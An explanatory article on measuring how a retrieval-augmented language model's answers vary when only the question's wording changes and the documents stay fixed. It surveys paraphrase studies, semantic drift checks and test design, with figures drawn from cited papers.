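# How wording changes a language model's answer when the documents stay the same

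## What is being tested when the documents are held fixed

Grounded generation means answering a question from documents placed in a language model's input. Examples include a bank's help assistant that answers from the bank's terms and conditions, and a search engine that writes a short answer above its results. When software searches for the documents automatically, the method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Grounding lets the model use information beyond what it learned in training. People can update the documents, and readers can check the answer against them.

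Such a system can still give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a paper from Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of two bank customers. One asks how to close a savings account, the other asks what steps to take to shut it down, and the assistant may give them different instructions. The new wording may have led the system to fetch different documents, or the model may have answered differently from the same documents. A fixed-evidence test rules out the first explanation by giving the model identical documents every time and changing only the wording of the question. If the answers then differ by more than they would on repeated runs of one wording, the change in wording caused the extra difference.

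### The parts of a grounded system

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG for a system with a retriever and a generator, the two components that current systems still have. The retriever selects documents for a question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and took the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. The generator is the language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. Their generator processed the passages one at a time and the system combined the results, whereas current systems more often put all the passages into a single prompt.

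That prompt contains more than the question and the documents. The system inserts both into a prompt template, which is a fixed set of instructions and a layout. The template can include a line such as "Answer only from the sources below", markers that show where each document begins, and a limit on length. *EntroPrefill* (2026), a method for trimming long prompts, assumes a layout in which the documents come before the question.

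In a conversation, earlier turns can also affect the wording of the question the answering model receives. *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who has just read that Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA and asks "When?" In the paper's system, a separate model used the exchange to rewrite the follow-up as "When was DNA discovered?", and the answering model received that question instead of the one the user typed.

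The question, the template and the earlier turns can all change while the documents stay identical. A fixed-evidence test changes only the question, because if the template changed too, the tester couldn't tell which edit affected the answer. Wordings that should all receive the same answer form a paraphrase set. The tester has to fix the documents deliberately, since rewording the question can also change which ones the retriever returns. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that different paraphrases of items from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, retrieved different documents, which added inconsistency before the generator began its answer.

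The generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one, and the generator repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. If the system picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same input can produce different answers. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling because it always picks the most probable token. The Capital One and Maryland researchers decoded deterministically in their main evaluations to avoid random sampling.

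### Consistency, accuracy and faithfulness

People use "reliable" for at least three properties of an answer. Consistency is agreement between the answers to a paraphrase set. Accuracy is whether an answer is right. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is whether the supplied documents support what the answer says. A short document, invented for the purpose, shows how easily they separate:

> Equipment desk. Members may borrow a projector for up to seven days. During exam weeks the limit is two days.

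Suppose one member asks "How long can I keep a projector?" and the system answers "Up to seven days." Another asks "What is the loan period for projectors?" and the system answers "Seven days, or two in exam weeks." The notice supports both answers, so both are faithful, but the first leaves out the exam-week limit, and a member who gets that answer during exams will bring the projector back late. Only comparing the two answers reveals the problem, so a faithfulness benchmark, which scores single answers against their documents, cannot replace a test of wording.

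If both wordings of the question produce the answer "Fourteen days" when the notice says "up to seven days", the answers are consistent but wrong. Answers can also be wrong when the model reads the notice correctly. If the desk cut the limit to five days last week and nobody replaced the notice, two answers of "up to seven days" are consistent and faithful to the notice but out of date.

An answer can also be accurate without support from the documents. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but the paper also shows the generator completing a book title from memory, so a model given documents can still use what it learned in training.

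How much consistency and accuracy can differ depends on the kind of question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* points out that when a question has one short correct answer, a model that gets every paraphrase right is necessarily consistent. With long answers, a model can give different but valid responses, or repeat the same useless one. The paper warns that "consistency is not correctness", and that a system that is wrong in the same way every time may look more authoritative than one whose answers vary. Its survey of earlier work also finds that researchers often write "factual consistency" when they mean faithfulness, so it helps to check whether a "consistency score" compares answers with documents or with each other.

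### Why identical documents do not guarantee identical answers

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) gives the usual account of retrieval, in which the retrieved context steers the generator towards accurate content and away from its possibly outdated memory. It therefore seems natural to expect that if the documents contain the answer and don't change, the model's answer won't change either, however the prompt is worded. This is partly right, since a document with one clear sentence on the point leaves less room for wording to affect the answer than no document at all.

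But the model does not look up the sentence and copy it out by rule. Both that review and Lewis and colleagues write the generator's probability for an answer in essentially this form:

$$P(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ its token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens already written, $z$ the documents and $x$ the question. In a current prompt it makes sense to count the template and the earlier turns as part of $x$ too. Even when $z$ is fixed, every factor of the product depends on $x$, so changing a word in $x$ may change each of those probabilities. Training can teach a model to treat paraphrases almost alike, and a good model may do so most of the time, but nothing in the formula guarantees this, so a tester has to measure it.

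Greedy decoding does not prevent a change in wording from changing the answer. In principle, it always gives the same answer to the same input, but inputs that differ by a single word can still get different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under one wording of the projector question the generator gives "Up" a probability of 0.50 as the first token and "Seven" 0.46, and that a second wording swaps the two probabilities. This small shift makes greedy decoding start the answer with "Seven" instead of "Up", and everything the generator writes afterwards depends on that first token.

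It is possible to say more exactly where the wording comes in. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which means that the processing of each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models use long inputs, notes the consequence for prompts that end with the question: the model processes the documents without having seen what it will have to answer. As long as everything before the question is the same, then, the model's internal representation of the documents is the same for every wording. The difference starts at the question. *EntroPrefill* gives the standard expression for the weight that a token at position $u$ puts on an earlier token at position $j$:

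$$A_{u,j} = \frac{\exp(q_u \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{v \le u} \exp(q_u \cdot k_v / \sqrt{d})}$$

The vector $k_j$ belongs to the earlier token, such as a word in a document, and $q_u$ belongs to the token now drawing on it, such as a word in the question. Both vectors have length $d$. Changing the wording leaves each $k_j$ in the documents the same but changes $q_u$, so the model can weight the same sentences differently.

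If the template puts the question first, even the model's representation of the documents depends on the wording. *Lost in the Middle* tested placing the question both before and after the material. In one artificial task, the model had to find the value for a given key among 300 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored 100% with this layout, while its worst-case score was 45.6% with the question only at the end. The change made little difference on questions over several documents. The models date from 2023 and the experiment varied the question's position, not its wording, but the result is reason enough to record where the template puts the question.

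### What reading-comprehension research had already found

Researchers in machine reading comprehension were testing models with reworded questions about an unchanged passage well before the term RAG was in use. Most of these models could answer only by selecting a span of the passage, using one probability for where it starts and another for where it ends. In one respect this grounded them more tightly than today's models, because they could not bring in outside facts, but they could still select the wrong span.

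Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for edits that kept a question's meaning but made a question-answering model get it wrong. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but when a second question mark was added, it answered "more than 1,050,000". Doubling the question mark made the model fail on 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and contracting "is" after words like "what" made it fail on 1%. The researchers selected these rules because they caused errors, so the rates don't show how often ordinary rewording does. Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, replaced important question words with synonyms and found accurate models "very fragile" to the change.

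Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. They generated paraphrases of questions from SQuAD, a standard set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, without using the models under test, and kept 1,062 that two human annotators both judged equivalent to the original. BERT, a Google language model that then outperformed people on SQuAD, had an F1 score of 90.78 on the original questions and 87.63 on the paraphrases. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer.

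That loss is modest, but it grew to 26 points, from 89.31 to 63.18, on 56 questions that Gan and Ng reworded by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. When asked in what year *Doctor Who* began to be shown in HDTV, a model correctly answered 2009. When asked since what year the show had "been televised" in HDTV, it answered 1963, which appears next to the word "televised" in the passage.

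A fall in average score can hide a good deal of change, though, because answers that go from wrong to right cancel out answers that go from right to wrong. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DuReader_robust*, counted the changes directly. Working with Chinese questions from the Baidu search engine, they took paraphrases from the search logs, had crowdworkers throw out the false ones, and left the passage and the correct answer as they were. Their measure, the different prediction ratio, is the share of pairs of an original question $q$ and a paraphrase $q'$ for which the model's predictions differ:

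$$\text{DPR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(q) \neq f(q')}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The figure was 22.73% for BERT-base, 19.88% for ERNIE 1.0 (Baidu's own model) and 16.44% for RoBERTa-large. In one example, the passage states that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT used words from the passage both times, but it answered "opaque amber" when asked which is more expensive, clear or opaque, and "clear amber" when asked which has the higher price, opaque or clear.

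The share of paraphrases that changed the answer, between a sixth and a quarter, is inflated by how the test items were chosen. Half of the roughly 1,200 items were included because a model built on ERNIE or RoBERTa had already changed its answer on them. It is hard to say how much this raised the ratio, because something differed between selection and scoring. If Tang and colleagues had scored the same models used for selection, the ERNIE and RoBERTa ratios would add up to at least 50%, but they add up to about 36%. The formula may also count a prediction as changed when the marked stretch is only one word longer. The results show that the effect was real and not rare in those models, but they do not estimate how often a user would have encountered it.

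The kind of rewording also mattered, and predictions changed more often when a paraphrase changed more words. In a sample of 100 items, ERNIE's answer changed in 1 of 8 cases where only the word order differed, in 6 of 35 where a synonym replaced a word, and in 7 of 30 where the paraphrase added or dropped a content word. The counts are small, and some of the paraphrases that added content words may not have kept quite the same meaning.

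Not every study found reading models sensitive to wording. Vakulenko and colleagues gave a BERT-based reader follow-up questions from conversations, both in their original form and as rewritten by human annotators to be complete, over the same passages. Of the rewritten questions that the reader answered exactly right, it also answered 77% correctly in their original, ambiguous form. The ranking of passages, by contrast, changed dramatically with small changes in the question. A reader can be stable under rewording because it makes little use of the question. For example, a model that answers "When?" correctly without being given the topic may be picking the likeliest-looking date in the passage. Vakulenko and colleagues raise the possibility of such shortcuts.

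All of these models are older and far smaller than today's, and researchers trained them only to mark answers. Their error rates do not carry over to a current system that writes free text from a long prompt. Not all recent paraphrase benchmarks fill this gap. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, keeps only questions that come without a passage, so it tests how a model answers from what it learned in training (the closed-book setting). The Capital One and Maryland experiments did hold the documents fixed, with generators from the newer Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the answers still varied with the wording.

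## Writing questions that differ only in wording

A changed answer is a fault in the system only if both questions mean the same thing. If the tester accidentally changes the meaning, the system may be right to answer differently, but the test will still record an inconsistency. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of how rewording shifts benchmark scores, requires that someone who reads only the reworded question still reach the answer to the original. In a grounded test, that reader also needs the documents.

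### Kinds of rewording

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several kinds of change to one question, "when does the cannes film festival take place". The first two rows below are invented to complete the list, and the other four use the paper's examples.

| Change | Reworded question | Does it keep the meaning? |
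|---|---|---|
| Synonym | When does the Cannes film festival happen? | Yes |
| Syntax | The Cannes film festival takes place when? | Yes |
| Formal tone | When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held? | Nearly, but "set to be" suggests the next festival |
| Added redundancy | I'm curious to know the specific dates or time frame for the Cannes Film Festival (a description of the festival follows) | Not quite, because it asks for more precision |
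| Typing error | when does the cannes film festival takr place | Yes, as long as a reader can recover the word |
| Added ambiguity | When might the Cannes Film Festival be held? | No |

"In May" is a reasonable answer to the original question but lacks detail as an answer to the redundant version, which mentions specific dates. A typing error like "takr" is harmless, but one wrong digit in a year or a flight number changes the question.

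Even small substitutions need checking. *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of automated paraphrasing, includes a case where GPT had to vary the prepositions in a sentence and turned "The family with young kids" into "The family alongside young kids". Human annotators agreed that this was an error.

Perçin and colleagues chose changes that should leave the meaning more or less intact, but one of these is added ambiguity, which they describe as making a question unclear or open to several readings. One way they do this is to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "rapper" with "artist". If the documents cover a rapper and a painter, the answer may rightly change. Such questions are still worth testing, because users ask vague questions, but they belong in a set of their own. So do questions that suggest an answer, such as "Does it not work?" It also makes sense to report each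 kind of change separately, because Perçin and colleagues found that the effects differed between kinds.

### Semantic drift and the gold-answer check

Researchers now usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and the model can change a question's meaning in a way that looks like harmless rewording. This is called semantic drift. In an example from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, Llama-3.1-70B paraphrased "What nationality was Person X?" as "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" The original answer, "American", does not answer the new question.

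The researchers dealt with this by putting the gold answer, meaning the benchmark's reference answer, into the paraphrasing prompt and requiring every paraphrase to have exactly that answer. The system under test never saw it. They then compared paraphrases written with and without the gold answer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from more than one article. The measure was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference:

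| Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% |
| Paraphrases written with the gold answer | 36.4% |
| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4% |

Accuracy fell by 9.6 points, about a quarter of the original score, without the gold answer, but by only 0.6 points with it. A study that left out the gold answer could have reported the larger loss as the model's sensitivity to wording, when much of it probably came from questions whose meaning had changed.

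Changes in meaning probably explain some of the lower accuracy, but the comparison measures only accuracy, which would also fall if a paraphrase kept the meaning but was harder to understand. The documents also don't seem to have stayed fixed, since the 36.4% matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for paraphrases that each retrieved their own documents, so some of the loss may have come from retrieval. The Capital One and Maryland researchers report seeing implied answers change in their early experiments, which supports their explanation, but people would have to read the paraphrases to determine how many had changed in meaning.

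Letting paraphrasers see the answer also has a drawback. Real users don't know the answer when they type a question. They might ask "Where was Person X from?", but a paraphraser who has to arrive at "American" may avoid that wording because the answer could also be a city. A question set written this way may leave out some of the loose wording that causes trouble in practice, and so make a system look more consistent than its users would find it. The researchers report that no paraphrase gave away the answer, but a paraphraser who knows the answer can still make the question more precise than the original.

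Two questions can have the same answer without being equivalent. "What nationality was Person X?" and "In which country was Person X born?" may both have the answer "the United States" for one person but different answers for another. Checking only the first person would miss the difference.

Questions that call for long answers may have no single reference answer. The same researchers left the gold answer out for their two long-form datasets and say the problem does not arise there. They do not report a comparison like the one on HotpotQA, and it is not obvious why a broad question should drift less than a narrow one.

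Other studies rely on weaker checks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. On average, the models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions. The researchers cite the models' behaviour to defend the paraphrases. The number of different answers grew steadily as they added paraphrases, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last.

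Neither result rules out drift in meaning. Drifted questions would also produce a larger number of different answers, and if the first and fifth paraphrases drifted equally often, their accuracy would still match. The fixed answer options probably reduced the effect of drift, because a slightly altered question may still have only one plausible option. Lunardi and colleagues call for further validation and plan manual checks. Until someone does those checks, the 15% to 30% includes an unknown share of questions whose meaning changed.

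### When the original question is unclear

A more basic objection is that even perfect paraphrases can get different answers when a question is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the answer depends on. For example, "How long can I keep a projector?" leaves out whether it is an exam week. One wording may prompt the model to give the general limit, and another may prompt it to add the exception for exam weeks. Both replies are reasonable. If most test questions are like this, then much of the apparent sensitivity to wording is a fault in the test, because the model is making sensible guesses about what the user wants.

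Recent work gives this objection some support. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, point out that many studies used prompts with minimal instructions, which did little to restrict the model's output. They compared such prompts with more specific ones and argue that underspecification accounts for a significant portion of the sensitivity. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models inferred omitted requirements 41.1% of the time, but underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or prompt, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

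Vague prompts explain a significant portion of the sensitivity to wording, but not all of it. Pecher and colleagues also studied classification, where a vague prompt may not make clear what form the answer should take. Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number of instructions.

The objection also applies only when both answers are defensible. It doesn't apply to the reading model that gave opposite answers about the price of amber, because the passage supported only one of them.

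*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) addresses the narrower complaint that the paraphrases are at fault. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Agreement that the paired questions had the same meaning exceeded 92% on every dataset and 95% on three of the four. The pattern of instability also remained under stricter filters, including one that kept a paraphrase only if all the model judges accepted it. If bad paraphrases had caused most of the instability, stricter filtering should have reduced it. But the filters could not remove vagueness already present in the original question, so these results answer only half of the objection.

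For each question, a tester can write a second version that supplies the missing condition, such as "How long can I keep a projector outside exam weeks?", and build a paraphrase set for each version. If the answers disagree across paraphrases of the original but not across those of the second version, underspecification is the likely cause. This is a different fault from giving conflicting answers to a clear question, but it may still be worth fixing, because users will keep asking the short version and the notice contains everything needed for a complete reply.

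### Checking the set with human raters

Published human checks of paraphrases vary a good deal in what they establish. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) had fluent or native speakers among the paper's own authors rate 20 paraphrases in each language. These were paraphrases of multiple-choice options, not questions, so the check gives little evidence about question paraphrases in general. In one failure, the question was "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and the paraphraser had turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected that the question asks for terms. The paraphrase was fine on its own and failed only next to the question, which is a good reason to show raters everything the answer depends on.

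A small share of bad paraphrases can also account for a large share of the changed answers. Let $e$ be the share of paraphrases in the set that have drifted, and $f$ the rate at which a sound paraphrase changes the system's answer. If every drifted paraphrase changes the answer, the share of changed answers that are due to drift is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}$$

With 5% drifted paraphrases and a true rate of 10%, this comes to about 34%. Bad questions could therefore cause a third of the apparent failures even in a set that is 95% sound. That share grows as the system gets steadier, because $f$ shrinks while $e$ stays the same.

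The raters should therefore see every pair on which the system's answers differed, or a large sample of those pairs, rather than just a random sample of all pairs. These should be mixed with pairs on which the answers agreed, and the raters should not see the system's answers or know which pairs are which. In a practical procedure, one rater first answers the reworded question from the documents, without seeing the original question. Three other raters then compare the two questions side by side and decide whether someone could reasonably want different answers to them.

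The tester then drops the pairs that fail and recalculates the result. Dropping them only from the pairs with changed answers would make the system look more consistent than it is, so the tester also has to estimate how many of the unchanged pairs were bad. Disagreement between raters is also worth recording. *Say It Another Way* lists paraphrases on which annotators could not agree. When people who know the subject can't agree on whether two questions mean the same thing, a change in the model's answer is weak evidence of a fault.

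### Ordinary paraphrases and paraphrases that break the model

So far the paraphraser has had no interest in the outcome. It is also possible to search for wordings that make a model fail. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to do this by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. In the first stage, the paraphraser learned to keep the meaning while varying the words. In the second, it wrote paraphrases of questions that another model had answered correctly, and its reward depended on that model's new answer:

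$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + D + W & \text{if the meaning is kept and } W > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ is higher for a paraphrase that differs more from other paraphrases of the same question. $W$ is 0 if the new answer is right, 1 if it only partly matches the reference and 2 if it is wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged both the paraphrases' meaning and the answers.

The researchers then measured how often one paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and how often at least one of five did. With the larger of their two paraphrasers and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, they found:

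| Model answering | One paraphrase | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.51% | 85.76% |
| GPT-5 | 6.20% | 14.57% |

The figures in the second column depend on how many paraphrases are tried. If each paraphrase had an independent 6.20% chance of breaking GPT-5's answer, at least one of five would break it about 27% of the time. The measured figure is roughly half that, which suggests that the failures cluster on certain questions and that many of the others are fairly stable.

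An ordinary user would not see these rates, because the paraphrasing prompt suggested double negatives, archaic language and other confusing styles. The untrained models used for comparison received the same prompt, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, made 50.77% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers wrong with a single paraphrase, more than the trained paraphraser did. The study did not test plain rewording, so it can't show how much the search added. It also counted only changes from right to wrong, and the models answered without documents, so the rates do not carry over to a system that answers from documents. A tester could use the same method on such a system by giving the answering model the same documents for every wording.

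Drift is a particular danger in a search like this, because a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning earns the full reward if the judge misses the change. Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students annotate each of 500 pairs. The annotators found that 83% of paraphrases kept the meaning, counting one per question, while DeepSeek-V3 found 87% on the full set. The figures are close, but the pairs came from randomly chosen questions rather than from the failures, where the judge's mistakes would be concentrated.

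An ordinary set of paraphrases can also stay too close to the original wording, which makes a system look stable whether or not it is. In the same study, Qwen3-4B kept the meaning in 98% of its paraphrases but scored only 0.40 for diversity, while DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning in 96% and scored 0.88.

Which of the two kinds of set to use depends on what the tester wants to claim. To estimate how often users will get different answers, the tester needs wordings that resemble what users type, ideally taken from user logs, and must choose them without looking at how the system responds. Such a set provides little information about rare failures. Even if 300 independent tests produce no changed answer, the true rate could still be about 1%. A set built by searching for wordings that change the answer can prove that a failure exists, and the tester can rerun its cases after every update. However,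 its failure rate depends on the search as much as on the system, and a better search might find failures even if this one finds none.

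## Holding the documents fixed and measuring what still varies

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tests a system in two ways. In the fixed-document run, the system retrieves documents once, for the original question, and the generator receives those documents with every paraphrase. In the normal run, each paraphrase retrieves its own documents. If the answers agree more often in the fixed-document run, the changing documents caused the extra disagreement in the normal run. Any disagreement that remains with fixed documents comes from the generator or from mistakes in scoring.

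### Three measures of consistency

Let $q_0$ be the original question, $p_1, \dots, p_n$ its paraphrases and $R(p)$ the set of documents that the retriever returns for wording $p$. Retriever consistency is the average overlap between the sets returned for two paraphrases:

$$C_{\text{ret}} = \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\; J\big(R(p_i), R(p_j)\big), \qquad J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

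Here $J$ is the Jaccard overlap, the number of documents the two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across both sets. It can look lower than expected. If two wordings each return five documents and three are the same, the two sets contain seven distinct documents, so the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. If two are the same, the overlap is 2/8, or 25%.

End-to-end consistency is the average agreement between answers when each wording retrieves its own documents:

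$$C_{\text{e2e}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j), \qquad y_i = \text{LLM}(p_i, R(p_i))$$

The function $\text{sim}$ can measure the overlap in words between two answers, or it can be the yes-or-no verdict of an LLM judge on whether they agree. Generator consistency is the same average for answers written from the original question's documents:

$$y_i^{\text{fixed}} = \text{LLM}(p_i, R(q_0))$$

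These averages compare the paraphrases only with each other, so generator consistency would still be 100% if all the paraphrases got the same answer and the original question got a different one. A tester can avoid this by including the original as one of the wordings. Jaccard overlap also ignores order, so two wordings that retrieve the same five documents in a different order score 100% even though the generator receives two different prompts.

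### What has to stay identical

Changing the order of the documents can change the answer. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five documents, one of which contained the answer. They kept that document in a set position, rearranged the other four and recorded how often the model gave a wrong answer. The rate was 50.8% with the answer document first and 85.5% with it fourth. The five documents came to under 1,000 tokens, so the errors were not caused by a very long input.

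Those rates probably overstate what one reordering does. Four documents can be arranged in 24 ways, and the paper's definition doesn't make clear whether a single bad arrangement was enough to count a question as a failure. A random shuffle had a much smaller effect on average accuracy, which fell by 0.3 to 5.7 points when Zhang and colleagues tested seven modified versions of the same model on three datasets. Either way, a tester who lets the order change along with the wording can't tell which one changed the answer.

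Keeping the documents in one order throughout solves that problem, but the result then applies only to that order. A more informative test repeats every paraphrase with the documents in several orders and compares wordings only when the order is the same. With five wordings and three orders, this takes 15 answers per question. It also shows whether wording or order affects the system's answers more.

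Truncation, or cutting documents to fit a length limit, can also change the evidence without anyone noticing. Perçin and colleagues cut every document to 100 words, which keeps the evidence the same for every wording of the question. A limit on the whole prompt is riskier because a longer question leaves less room for documents, so the end of the last document may be cut for one wording but not for another. Paraphrases that add redundant words are the most likely to cause this. Perçin and colleagues used five 100-word documents, which fit easily within their limit of 4,096 tokens.

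Some systems also rerank, shorten or summarise the documents after retrieval, using the question as a guide. The tester should run such a step once, for the original question, and save the result. Across all the wordings in a set, the following should be identical:

- the text of each document, including its title, date and any markers around it
- the order of the documents
- the point at which the system cuts each document
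- the prompt template, including the position of the question
- any earlier turns of the conversation
- the model version, the decoding settings and the limit on answer length

If the system rewrites questions before the generator receives them, the tester can either switch that step off or count it as part of the system under test. If the step stays on, two wordings may turn into the same question, which makes the system look steadier but shows little about the generator. The easiest way to check the setup is to save the complete prompts and compare them automatically to confirm that only the question differs.

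### How much the answers still varied

The Capital One and Maryland researchers tested two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with greedy decoding. Each question had five paraphrases, and the retriever returned five 512-token passages from Wikipedia. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, have questions that require combining several facts. To test longer answers, the researchers used Natural Questions and ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations.

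The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that an LLM judge found consistent, which is not the same as the percentage of questions with stable answers. Llama-3.3-70B judged Llama's answers and GPT-4o judged Qwen's, so small differences between the two generators may come from the judges. The paper gives no figures for Qwen on Natural Questions.

| Dataset | Document overlap | Llama, end-to-end | Llama, fixed documents | Qwen, end-to-end | Qwen, fixed documents |
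|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 73.0 | 87.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 77.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 49.5 | 67.3 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 35.3 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | – | – |

Fixing the documents made the answers more consistent in every case, but a lot of disagreement remained. On Natural Questions, 46.8% of Llama's answer pairs disagreed end to end, and 31.8% still disagreed when the documents were identical. Across the six datasets, between half and three-quarters of Llama's disagreement remained, so a retriever that returned the same documents for every paraphrase would remove at most half of it. Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the judge's mistakes.

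Average accuracy barely changed. The first four rows below show Llama's exact-match scores, and the last two show the share of answers that an LLM judge marked correct, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Original question | Paraphrases, own documents | Paraphrases, fixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| HotpotQA | 37.0 | 36.4 | 33.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 |
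| MuSiQue | 8.0 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| ELI5 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 61.0 | 58.8 | 57.9 |

Wording would seem to matter little if accuracy were the only measure. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they could in the reading-comprehension tests, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

To measure the retriever's contribution, the researchers grouped the Natural Questions items by how much the documents retrieved for each item's paraphrases overlapped. In the 31% of questions with less than 20% overlap, Llama's consistency was 41.5% end to end and 67.0% with fixed documents, a gap of 25.5 points. The gap was 14.4 points in the middle group and 4.3 points in the 24% of questions with at least 50% overlap (64.9% end to end and 69.2% with fixed documents).

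The changing documents are a more likely reason for the wider gap than the difficulty or vagueness of the questions. If questions whose paraphrases retrieve different documents were harder or vaguer than the others, the generator should have been less consistent on them even with fixed documents, but its consistency stayed between 67.0% and 69.2% in all three groups.

### How precise these figures are

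The number of test questions has to be inferred from the results. Except for scores that measure partial word overlap, the untrained systems' accuracies on the original questions are whole percentages for both generators and every dataset. A test with 100 questions per dataset would produce this pattern, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the number were much larger and not a multiple of 100.

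The number of scored paraphrases is less clear. The paper gives it as five per question, but the paraphrase accuracies on TriviaQA, MuSiQue and ELI5 fall on thirds of a percentage point, such as 73.3% and 58.7%. With 100 questions, scoring three paraphrases per question would produce such values.

A sample of 100 questions leaves wide margins. If $p$ is the average consistency and $m$ the number of questions, each question contributes a score between 0 and 1, and the usual 95% margin of error is at most about

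$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The formula omits the number of answer pairs because pairs from the same question are not independent. With $m = 100$, the margin is up to 9 points either way for Llama's 68.2% on Natural Questions and up to 6 points for its 88.5% on TriviaQA. So the difference between those two datasets is probably real, but the differences among the other five are small enough to be due to chance.

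The breakdown by document overlap is even less certain. The group with the most overlap would contain only about 24 questions, so each of its averages has a margin of error of up to 19 points. Its remaining gap of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance, but the 25.5-point gap in the group with the least overlap is much harder to explain by chance.

The Capital One and Maryland researchers also varied the number of documents and the decoding method for a version of Llama they had trained to be more consistent. Its generator consistency on Natural Questions was 75.5% with five documents and 72.8% with fifteen. With five documents and random sampling instead of greedy decoding, it ranged from 71.8% to 74.0% across three common sampling methods. These differences are all within the margin of error for 100 questions, so they can't establish that fifteen documents are worse than five, but they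 suggest that the result does not depend heavily on these settings.

Both generators are also small by current standards, with about eight billion and three billion parameters, and a larger model may vary less. In Yu and colleagues' closed-book test, paraphrasing a question turned a correct answer into a wrong one far less often for GPT-5 than for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of that advantage probably carries over to questions with documents, but the percentages above are no substitute for testing the system someone plans to use.

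### Identical documents may not contain the answer

Even when the generator gets the same documents for every wording, they may not contain what it needs. This matters most for MuSiQue, where Llama with fixed documents matched the reference answer exactly only 11.0% of the time, and 15.0% of its answers contained the reference answer anywhere. When a question needs several facts, a single search for five passages can easily find the first and miss the next. The model then has to either guess or say that it can't answer, and a small change in wording may be enough to change the guess.

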